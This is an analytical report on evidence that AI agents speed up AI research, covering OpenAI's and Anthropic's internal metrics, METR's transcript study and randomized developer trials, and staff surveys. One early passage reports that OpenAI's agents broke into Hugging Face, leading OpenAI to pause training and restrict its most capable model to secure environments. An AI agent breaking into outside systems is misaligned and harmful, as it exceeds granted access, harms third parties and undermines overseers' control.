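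Labs can also run more agents because they have more hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, based on chip sales and an index of how well chips run models. It also reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year. Agent hours could therefore have risen without any improvement in the agents, although the extra capacity doesn't explain why researchers chose to use it for agents.

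The number of experiments is a closer measure of research output. At OpenAI, the number per active experimenter rose through 2026, and August was the highest month since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that the rise coincided with greater use of Codex, but also with significant growth in its available compute. OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of experiments per unit of compute, which would help separate the two causes.

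Counting experiments also gives a small test the same weight as a major training run. Experiments per person reached a record in August, when OpenAI was holding back work on Astra, its most capable model. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra to more secure environments. Over the following week, the chips it allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent in the training workloads it analysed.

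Researchers increased their use of other models by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop. OpenAI concludes that researchers will move compute to other uses when new controls block their first choice. It also suggests that researchers wanted to run more experiments than their chips allowed. If so, agents that help people prepare experiments faster will mostly lengthen the queue for chips, unless they also reduce the compute each experiment needs or help people choose better experiments.

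### What OpenAI's agents work on

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by the phases of research in Epoch AI's task list. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale rather than its task list, so we don't know how far agents lead the work at OpenAI or how Anthropic's agents divide their output among the phases.

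Token counts are a poor measure of agents' influence on planning, because important decisions can be very short. An agent's advice to drop a project may save a researcher a month but take only a few words, while the project's code would take hundreds of thousands. The small share of output that goes to planning therefore doesn't prove that agents have little influence on plans, though it is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities.

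People at OpenAI have also been asking each other for less help. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with experiments that wouldn't run. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to work on improving its systems. Daily new posts also fell in one of the main chat channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions.

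This is some of the more persuasive evidence in the post because it doesn't rely on an AI judge to rate the help, and people who got bad answers from an agent would probably have gone back to the channel. The drop also matches the rise in tokens spent on technical help. Better documentation or more reliable systems could have contributed to the drop, and OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the change saved. But the change would save time for both the person who was stuck and the colleague who used to answer.

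### The research intern

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and it says in the post that it has met the goal. It defines the intern as a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment itself.

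The definition doesn't specify how often an agent must succeed or how much help it can have. An agent that completed one in five three-day tasks, with someone correcting it every hour, could arguably meet it, and so could a far more useful agent that completed nineteen in twenty after a single instruction. OpenAI's claim is probably true, but people could agree with it and still disagree widely about what the system can do. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A claim to have reached that goal would be more informative if someone outside OpenAI had written the test beforehand.

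The most relevant evidence for the intern claim is how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several of these groups. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention, which is compatible with the definition of an intern because it includes human direction. But the definition also extends to tasks of a few days, and the tasks in this group would take a person a day at most.

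OpenAI left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its success rates. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 10 clearly failed and 50 were hard to judge, the published success rate would be 80 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 90 per cent. Research probably produces more of these unclear cases than ordinary programming does, because a program either passes or fails its tests, while people can disagree about what an experiment's result means even when it ran perfectly. The success rates may therefore describe the engineering in OpenAI's research better than the research itself. OpenAI also removed points on its chart that came from fewer than fifty sessions or fifty users. This reduced noise but probably also removed some of the longest tasks, which people attempt less often.

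### Success at Anthropic

Anthropic reports from its logs that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on internal users' most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Carelessness among users wouldn't explain the higher success rate, though it could explain the fall in interventions.

The improvement seems to have continued. gentic.news, summarising the company's *When AI builds itself*, reports that Claude succeeded on 76 per cent of the hardest open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier.

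Staff choose which tasks to give agents, which can distort the trend in success rates in either direction. People learn what agents are good at, which raises the success rate even if the model stays the same. They also give agents harder tasks as models improve, which lowers it. Comparing tasks of similar difficulty removes some of the distortion, but two tasks that would each take a person six hours can differ greatly in how well they suit an agent. Still, a rise in the success rate from about a quarter to about three-quarters in six months is hard to explain by better task selection, particularly since OpenAI's rates rose over much of the same period. Agents very probably got better at the labs' own work in the first half of 2026.

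### Time saved on logged tasks

A success rate doesn't measure how much time an agent saved. METR tried to estimate this from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. METR doesn't train frontier models, but its staff do some work similar to the labs', with the same tools.

The study calculated a time savings factor for each person and day by dividing the estimated time the work would have taken without AI by the time spent with AI. It measured the time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message to an agent. Each window counted once, even if the person was directing several agents. To estimate the time without AI, one model condensed the transcripts and another, GPT-5, estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful output. GPT-5 was instructed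 to give no credit for failed or abandoned work, or for time spent setting up agents.

The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Running agents in parallel may explain much of the difference between staff, though the study can't establish this. The extra jobs may also have been less valuable.

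METR's finding that an AI judge comes within a factor of two or three of human estimates rests on only 34 comparisons, and in most of them the judge gave the longer time. Several staff members also estimated their own speedup over a few days, and all their estimates were below the figure from the transcripts. The ten-minute windows can overstate or understate the time people spend working. A person who types one message and leaves is counted as working for the full ten minutes, while half an hour spent reading an agent's code without typing is not counted at all.

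METR's author calls the factor a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive the staff became. One reason is that people use AI for "Cadillac tasks", the author's term for things they would otherwise have skipped. In the checks on the judge, one staff member looked back at eight pieces of work and would have done only about half of them without AI. The work they would have skipped made up 47 per cent of the estimated time. If it were worth nothing, a speed gain of four would become a value gain of about 2.1. It was presumably worth something, so the real value gain would lie between 2.1 and four.

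The transcripts also leave out whatever people do without Claude Code. In the author's example, a researcher spends four hours a day coding, four times faster than before, and four hours in meetings. She now does twenty hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day, 2.5 times as much as before. That calculation assumes that she can make good use of sixteen hours' worth of code for every four hours of meetings. If her projects instead need an hour of meetings for each hour of coding by hand, work that used to take eight hours now takes five, and the gain is only 1.6 times. The same log fits both results, and choosing between them requires knowing whether the extra code was worth writing.

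The author hoped that AI developers would analyse their own transcripts in this way and publish the results. OpenAI's September post contains no such estimate. According to the account that Mowshowitz quotes, METR later saw much more of Anthropic's data, including its spending on agents over time and internal documents about autonomous research. But METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster. In the statement, which ETV Bharat carried in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis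 within weeks.

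## Randomized trials of developers with and without AI

METR's estimates of time saved, which METR bases on agents' logs, depend on an AI judge's guess at how long the work would have taken without AI. An experiment can measure that time directly by having people do some of their tasks without AI.

### Assigning tasks by coin flip

Ordinary records don't allow a fair comparison of work with and without AI, because developers choose when to use it. Suppose a developer gives the ten easiest of her twenty tasks to an agent and does the rest by hand. The agent's tasks take her an hour each and the others take three. Because the agent's tasks were easier to begin with, AI may not have made her three times faster. If she instead flips a coin for each task and uses AI only on heads, the hard tasks will tend to be split evenly between the two groups. Any difference in average time then comes from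 AI or luck, and luck matters less as the number of tasks grows. Researchers express the uncertainty due to luck as a 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

The developer also has to list her tasks before randomly assigning each one to be done with or without AI. With AI, she might split a job into five small pull requests instead of one, and a count of pull requests would show a fivefold gain. With a fixed list, she can show a gain only by finishing the same tasks sooner.

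A trial like this measures AI's effect only on the tasks people listed. It can also understate the effect, because what a developer learns from AI on one task may help her on a later task she does without AI.

### Trials of the first coding tools

The first trials tested tools that mainly suggested code as people typed. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that when Sida Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a basic web server, those with GitHub Copilot, one such tool, worked 55.8 per cent faster. It also describes three field experiments by Zheyuan Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers, in which AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26 per cent. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) adds that junior developers got most of the gain, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing measurable.

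Google ran an internal trial in 2024 with 96 of its full-time engineers. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) says the trial aimed to measure how three AI features affected the time engineers spent on a complex, enterprise-grade task. The features completed code, adjusted pasted code and turned plain-language requests into code. Engineers were about 21 per cent faster with them.

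*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which is the source of that figure for Google, identifies two weaknesses in the earlier trials. Some used artificial tasks, such as the web server, which resembles much of the text models learn from. Others used real work but counted lines of code, commits or pull requests, all of which AI can increase without making anyone more productive. No earlier trial had given experienced developers a fixed list of real tasks in projects they knew well.

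### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. Most had been software engineers for over a decade. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and reviewers held new code to a high standard.

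The developers listed bugs, features and other work they wanted to do anyway, and split longer jobs into pieces of two hours or less where they could. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. They finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, which took two hours each on average. METR paid them $150 an hour.

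On tasks that allowed AI, the developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat window and agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models at the time. On the other tasks, they could use search engines but no generative AI.

The developers reported their own working time. They counted the hours spent on a first version and on any changes a reviewer asked for, but not the days waiting for the review. They also recorded their screens so the researchers could check these reports. On tasks with usable recordings, using the recorded time instead of the reported time gave nearly the same result.

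Some tasks are much longer than others, and a few long ones in either group could distort a simple average. The researchers therefore used the developers' forecasts to adjust for difficulty, with this equation:

log *T* = α + β × *AI* + δ × log *F* + ε

Here *T* is the time a task took, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time it would take without AI, and *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. ε covers everything else that affected the time. The percentage change in time due to AI is *e*^β − 1. Adjusting for *F* made a considerable difference. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34 per cent longer, but the developers' forecasts suggest those tasks were slightly harder, at 116 minutes without AI against 106 for the other tasks.

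After the adjustment, tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI. In a later post, METR (2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 2 to 39 per cent. At the central estimate, a task that takes two hours without AI would take about two hours and 23 minutes when AI is allowed.

Becker and colleagues checked whether flaws in the experiment could explain the result. Developers used AI in 3 of the 54 recordings reviewed from tasks where it was banned, and didn't use it in about a sixth of the recordings from tasks where it was allowed. Both make the two groups more alike, so they would hide part of an effect rather than create one. Some developers didn't finish all their assigned tasks, but those who did were slowed down by 21 per cent. Several other ways of calculating the effect also showed a slowdown.

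### The gap between perceived and measured speed

The developers expected AI to make them faster, and after the trial they still believed it had. Becker and colleagues also described the trial in detail to 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning, some of them from frontier labs, and offered them money for accurate forecasts, but their forecasts were even less accurate than the developers'.

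| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

A developer who believes a task took 80 minutes instead of 100 believes she worked 1.25 times as fast as normal. She actually worked at 0.84 times her normal speed, so she overestimated her speed by a factor of about 1.5.

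The developers misjudged how much AI would affect their speed overall, but they had some idea of which tasks suited it. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown was worst where they expected the least help. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take were also fairly accurate in relative terms, with a correlation of around 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

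Nate Rush, one of the paper's main authors, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that their work "does not fully speak to" the cause of the mistake. One possibility is that people judge speed partly by effort. Some participants found that work with AI took less effort, and 69 per cent kept using Cursor after the trial ended. Someone may be less tired after an hour of reading suggestions and waiting than after an hour of writing code, and may remember the hour as shorter. But other participants noticed no difference in effort.

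### Where the time went

The team labelled 84 hours of usable screen recordings by activity, in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the model and checking its output. They were also idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI's output took about 9 per cent of their time and waiting took about 4 per cent.

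Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was the developers' overoptimism about how much AI helped them. The developers could have stopped using AI whenever it slowed them down, so a large slowdown was possible only because they didn't notice it.

Two other causes were the developers' expertise and the size of the projects. Developers slowed down more on the kinds of tasks they knew best, where they had little to learn from a model. One developer thought AI had saved him three hours with a programming feature he had never used before. Another said no agent could do better than him in the specialised part of the code he maintained. In large projects, the models sometimes changed unrelated files, and developers had to find and undo the changes.

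The models were also unreliable. Developers accepted less than 44 per cent of the code that Cursor generated. Three-quarters of them read every line of the AI's code, and more than half often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding everything and doing it by hand.

The fifth cause was that the model lacked knowledge nobody had written down. For example, a maintainer may know that an odd line of code exists because some users still have files in an old format. A model without that information may delete the line.

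One participant was the only active maintainer of jsdom, a project of about a million lines that imitates much of a web browser. He used the agent to write large numbers of similar tests, but they kept breaking the project's conventions, even with dozens of examples in neighbouring folders. After he refined his instructions, it would produce three or four good tests in a row and then go wrong in some strange way, so he had to start a new session. When he asked a model to implement part of a web standard, it added a constant that isn't in the standard, and he ended up arguing with it about removing the constant. He enjoyed the repetitive tasks more with AI, because getting the agent to do all the work became a kind of game, but he didn't think they went faster.

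These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for each is weaker than the evidence for the slowdown itself. Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks comparable overall, but dividing the tasks by familiarity or expected benefit leaves fewer in each comparison. With 21 factors to examine, a few will also seem to matter by chance. The researchers give the same warning.

### Objections to the trial

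Critics pointed out that the trial had only 16 developers. Using 246 tasks reduces the role of luck in how tasks were assigned, but it doesn't make the developers more typical. The researchers recruited them partly through their own contacts, and people who relied heavily on AI may have declined to join. Three-quarters of the participants slowed down, so a few extreme cases don't explain the average. Still, the confidence interval for the slowdown starts at 2 per cent, so AI may have made almost no difference to these developers. The trial provides stronger evidence that AI did not come close to saving them the 24 per cent of their time that they expected.

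Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, suspected that these tools take much longer to master than people expect and that the developers in the trial were still early in learning them. More than half had never used Cursor before the trial, and the only developer then known to have over 50 hours of experience with it had worked faster with AI.

In his reply, which Willison published, Rush noted that earlier trials had found gains among developers who had no more experience with their tools than the participants in this trial. Over 90 per cent of the participants had reasonable experience of prompting models, which reviewers had considered the main skill before they knew the results. He added that long experience with AI might make people worse at working without it, in which case AI would seem to help more only because their unaided work had declined. Rush accepted that some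 skills might take hundreds of hours to acquire, and that the trial couldn't test for these.

The evidence for a learning curve later weakened. A second participant told Becker and colleagues that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. He had worked more slowly with AI, and including his tasks lowers the estimate for the most experienced group from a speedup of about 25 per cent to roughly zero. Two people can't settle the question, but the trial no longer offers much support for Willison's theory.

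The researchers largely accept the objection that the projects were unusually large, old and familiar to the developers. They write that their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. This fits the company records that He and colleagues studied, in which adopting AI raised output far more in recent repositories than in older ones.

The trial is also weak evidence about current tools. Participants did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, worked mainly on one task at a time, and typically had the model write no more than a few thousand tokens per request. Becker and colleagues warned that better models might soon speed developers up in the same setting.

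### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out whether this had happened. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The design was much the same, but the pay fell to $50 an hour. By then, agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become common among open-source developers.

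| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Tasks per hour with AI (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference. The change between the trials is somewhat clearer. If we treat the original result and the returning developers' result as independent, the ratio of time taken with AI to time taken without it fell by about 31 per cent, with a rough interval of 5 to 50 per cent. But the ten developers who returned were not a random selection from the original 16, and the estimate also depends on the new data being sound.

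Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data were an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping developers. Some readers nevertheless took the data as proof that AI now made developers 18 per cent more productive. Bowley (2026) set out to correct this misreading in *METR’s developer productivity research*.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More than before declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent told METR that they had left some tasks off their lists because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided listing tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

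The lower pay probably made this worse, since a developer might do tedious work for $150 an hour but not for $50. Some participants were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

Agents made developers' time harder to measure. A developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while it runs has to decide how to divide her time between them. If she counts all of it toward both tasks, AI will seem slower than it is. If she counts only the minutes she spent typing instructions, AI will seem faster than it is, because switching between tasks also takes time. METR also learned of differences in quality, such as more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, which the recorded time doesn't reflect.

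### What happens when developers withhold tasks

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. Random assignment doesn't prevent it, because it only applies to the tasks that developers submit. If developers hold back the tasks that AI would help with most, the trial can accurately measure AI's effect on the submitted tasks and still greatly underestimate its effect on their work as a whole.

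Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would halve the time on 30 of them, and she withholds those 30 from the trial. AI would save 4 per cent of the time on the other 70.

| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 submitted | 70 | 67.2 | 4% |
| 30 withheld | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| All 100 | 100 | 82.2 | About 18% |

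The trial would show a saving of 4 per cent, while the true saving is about 18 per cent. Adding more tasks of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval around 4 per cent, making the wrong answer look more certain.

The distortion can be much larger if the withheld tasks are long. If AI saves 4 per cent on ten two-hour tasks and cuts an eleventh, like the developer's example, from twenty hours to two, the total falls from 40 hours to 21.2, a saving of 47 per cent. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial again gives 4 per cent. However, 47 per cent may overstate the value she gains from AI, because without it she might never have spent twenty hours on that task.

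The original trial offers some evidence that developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most, since the slowdown disappeared on tasks where they expected AI to save a lot of time. It's therefore reasonable to think that AI would have saved more time on the tasks they withheld in the follow-up. METR thinks its estimates are likely a lower bound on AI's effect on these developers. It also believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the change.

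These selection effects get worse as the tools improve, because fewer developers will agree to work without AI and participants will withhold more tasks. A trial of this design could therefore keep showing a small gain while the true gain grew. For the same reason, comparing the results of METR's two trials doesn't give a reliable trend.

### Other ways to run a trial

METR has considered paying more and running shorter, more intensive trials, so that developers would tolerate working without AI for a few days. It has also considered randomly assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Developers could then no longer withhold tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, but those who like AI would be even less willing to join if they might lose it for the whole trial. This design would also need many more participants, because developers differ from one another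 far more than one developer's tasks do after adjusting for length. Another option METR has considered is giving everyone the same task, as the earliest trials did, though that would be less realistic.

METR has since tried a version of the third option. In the research note *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further for a particular purpose, so this is a small piece of real AI research engineering. METR randomly assigned each participant either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

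Everyone in the pilot had a capable model, so nobody had to agree to work without AI. The pilot also had only one task, so nobody could withhold tasks. But the baseline was an older model, Opus 4.6, rather than no AI, so the pilot didn't measure how much faster people were with Fable 5 than by hand. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, people with Fable 5 would be 1.8 times as fast as by hand. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast at this task, they would be about 2.7 times as fast with Fable 5.

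The factor of 1.8 also depends on how progress slows over the eight hours. Suppose a script takes 100 minutes to run, and people with Opus 4.6 cut this to 40 minutes after 4.4 hours of work and to 38 after eight. Someone with Fable 5 who reaches 38 minutes after 4.4 hours counts as 1.8 times faster, although her script then takes only 5 per cent less time to run than theirs did. With steadier progress, the same factor would mean a much larger difference in results.

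METR's notes get less review than its full research posts, and the researchers present this one as a pilot of the method. They also chose a task where success is easy to measure by timing a script, so a model can try many changes and keep those that help. Much of AI research is harder to score, and the gain from a better model may be smaller there.

### What carries over to frontier labs

The 19 per cent slowdown should not be used as an estimate for a lab today, because the tools have changed too much since the 2025 trial. Developers in that trial typically sent short requests to one model at a time, whereas OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 worth of tokens a day at customer prices in October 2026, according to an update from the company. OpenAI also estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October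 2026. A trial that takes half a year to run and report may be out of date when it is published.

Some of the causes METR found probably apply at labs. Researchers there are also experts who work on large shared systems, such as the code that coordinates thousands of chips in a training run. They know which experiments failed last year and why a strange setting exists, information an agent may lack unless someone has written it down. On this kind of code, we should expect AI to help an expert less than a newcomer, even though both have gained from better models.

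Other research code is more like the small new projects for which the 2025 paper predicted gains. A researcher who wants to test an idea may write a few hundred lines from scratch, use a method she has never tried and delete the code a week later. She has no old conventions to follow, and no outside reviewer checks the style. The mix of these two kinds of work varies between labs and people, so the average effect in open-source maintenance can't predict the average effect in a lab, even with identical tools.

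METR's tasks also differ from the work of lab researchers. METR asked for tasks of two hours or less and excluded design discussions and reviewing other people's code. Lab researchers also launch training runs, monitor them and interpret the results. OpenAI reports that its agents, working alone, succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. The gain from AI for a group of researchers therefore depends heavily on how they divide their time.

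The trials also measure only individual developers. A developer in the METR trial who finished early could start her next task, but a lab researcher who finishes early may have to wait for compute. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, warned that improvements for individuals don't amount to the same acceleration for the whole company. Even a perfect trial of coding would not test whether faster coding leads to faster AI progress.

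The gap between perceived and measured speed is probably the finding most relevant to labs, because so much of their evidence comes from asking staff. Machine-learning experts, some of them at frontier labs, misjudged AI's effect by more than the participants did. Still, dividing every lab's self-reported speedup by 1.5 would be a mistake, because that factor comes from one group of developers using one generation of tools. People may also judge better when the gain is large enough to be obvious. For example, a researcher who finishes a three-week job in two days is unlikely to have been slowed down by AI, though one who thinks it saved her 20 per cent of her time may well have been.

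Labs could run better trials without taking AI away from anyone. When a new model is ready for internal use, a lab could give it to a random half of its researchers for two weeks while the rest keep the previous one, then compare how many planned experiments each group completes and how much compute it uses. This would measure only what the newest model adds, and a competitive lab may not want to delay anyone's access by even two weeks. But it would test current tools on real research, and an outside group such as METR could choose the outcome measure before the trial began.

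## What researchers say about their own speedup

Asking people how much AI speeds them up costs far less than running a randomized trial, and it doesn't require anyone to work without AI. But METR's 2025 trial showed that even experienced developers can badly misjudge their own gains. Anthropic has surveyed its staff several times since then, and their estimates rose from a 50 per cent gain in August 2025 to about four times the output in March 2026.

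### Anthropic's survey of 132 staff

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. On average, they said they used Claude in 59 per cent of their daily work and that it made them 50 per cent more productive. They recalled that a year earlier they had used it in 28 per cent of their work and that it had made them 20 per cent more productive.

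Anthropic got 68 of the responses by posting the survey in Slack channels. It got the other 64 by messaging 207 people on 20 research and product teams, so about two-thirds of the people it contacted directly didn't answer. The company acknowledges that people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond. The responses also weren't anonymous, so some people may have hesitated to tell their employer that its main product didn't help them much.

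The survey also asked how Claude had changed the time people spent on each type of task and how much they produced. For most types, people reported spending slightly less time and getting considerably more done. But some reported spending much more time, either because they had to clean up Claude's code or because they kept working on problems they would once have dropped. Anthropic couldn't tell what people did with the time they saved.

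Anthropic compares the 50 per cent gain with a 67 per cent rise in merged pull requests per engineer after its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. The figures are similar, but both could be too high, because building a tool that nobody needed adds a pull request and may make its builder feel productive.

Respondents estimated that 27 per cent of their work with Claude, including interactive dashboards, documentation and exploratory work, would not have happened without it. Since they used Claude in 59 per cent of their work, about 16 per cent of everything they did was new. If those new tasks were worthless and respondents had counted them in full, a 50 per cent gain in output would shrink to 26 per cent. The tasks surely had some value, so the real gain would be between those two figures.

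### Polls of heavy users

Anthropic also ran much smaller polls to help judge whether a new model could replace a junior researcher. It reports them in system cards, the documents it publishes with its models to explain how it tested them. For the Claude Opus 4.5 card in late 2025, Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff, mostly from its 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, took notes, then estimated how much more productive it made them.

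The median reported productivity gain was 100 per cent, a doubling, and the mean was 220 per cent. Half of the group reported gains below 100 per cent, so the other half must have averaged gains of more than 340 per cent, or over 4.4 times their normal productivity.

The heavy users in the Opus 4.5 poll had tested the model more carefully than most survey respondents would. But they presumably use Claude so much because it works well for them. In the August survey, about 18 people, or 14 per cent of respondents, said that Claude more than doubled their productivity. That is as many people as took part in the whole Opus 4.5 poll. If Anthropic had polled only its heaviest users in August, it might also have found a median near 100 per cent. The rise from 50 to 100 per cent is therefore poor evidence that the newer model helped people more.

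Most of the 18 would rather have lost Opus 4.5 than Claude Code. This suggests that much of their gain came from the software that lets the model edit files and run commands. An older model with the same software might have given them a good part of that gain.

In early 2026, Anthropic polled 16 staff about Opus 4.6. None thought the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job with current or near-future tooling, though some thought it could with powerful enough tooling.

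### The fourfold figure

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from across its research teams about Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. The company asked how much they produced with the model compared with having no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much.

The condition about projects should have led people to leave out some of the work they did only because AI made it easy. It doesn't exclude all such work, since a researcher can stay on the same project and add twenty graphs that she would never have made without AI.

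| Date of the gain | Who estimated it | Productivity or output (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 132 engineers and researchers, looking back a year later | 1.2 (average) |
| August 2025 | The same 132 people | 1.5 (average) |
| Late 2025 | 18 technical staff, mostly heavy users | 2.0 (median), 3.2 (mean) |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff | About 4 (median) |

These figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic changed who it asked, what it asked and which statistic it reported. Still, the median of 4 is well above the figures in the earlier rows, and sampling alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 130 people came from across the research teams rather than from a list of heavy users.

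Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was "somewhat lower" than the median answer. It says many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases in their estimates or subtleties in the question, and points out that METR has found developers can overestimate their gains. METR describes the survey as a Slack poll, so respondents may have thought far less about their answers than the 18 testers of Opus 4.5 did.

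Anthropic reports in the Mythos Preview system card that the answers varied widely. It also describes a separate poll of 18 people, one of whom thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three more months of work on its tooling. Respondents said its weaknesses included managing itself through vague week-long tasks, checking its results and understanding the organisation's priorities. These answers are compatible with a fourfold gain in output, because a model can do most of the work on a task and still need a person to choose the task and catch the mistakes.

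Anthropic suspected that even these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as happened with the previous model. If a short conversation can change people's minds about whether a model could do a colleague's job, their answers to a quick poll about their own output are probably not firm either.

In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic heard several reports that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up, each contribution seemed real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic followed up only on the positive claims, so it could not have found contributions that people had underrated.

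### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR ran a larger and more detailed survey, which wasn't limited to one company. Its 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. They had been programming for an average of 12 years but had used coding agents for only seven months.

METR asked one question about speed and three about value, which it defined as whatever respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable. For the first value question, respondents estimated how many months it would have taken them, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as the past month's. For the second, they estimated how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would need to hire as a replacement. For the third, they expressed the same gain as a fraction of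 value, so someone who answered "two months" to the first value question should have answered about a half.

The median speed gain was 3 times, while the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR also asked one of the value questions about other years, and the median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

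The spread from 1.4 to 2 is a reason to be cautious about these estimates. The months question and the fraction question asked for the same number in different ways, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the answers. METR also expected the question about copies to produce the largest answers, because two people rarely get twice as much done as one, but that pattern didn't clearly appear. Individual respondents' answers to the three questions were only moderately correlated, so the wording can noticeably change a person's estimate even when they are trying to be consistent.

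METR found participants through GitHub, university directories, its staff, their professional networks and the social network X. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed took part. Selection effects could therefore be large, since people who finish a long survey about AI may have thought about it unusually hard or hold unusual views. METR paid about 70 per cent of the participants, at an average of $200 each, which may have attracted some who had no strong opinion.

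METR removed ten responses that showed many signs of carelessness. The most common sign overall was a working week that added up to far more than 100 per cent. How strictly METR filters the data barely affects most of the main results, but it can change the median speed gain, so the figure of 3 is less certain than it looks.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions.

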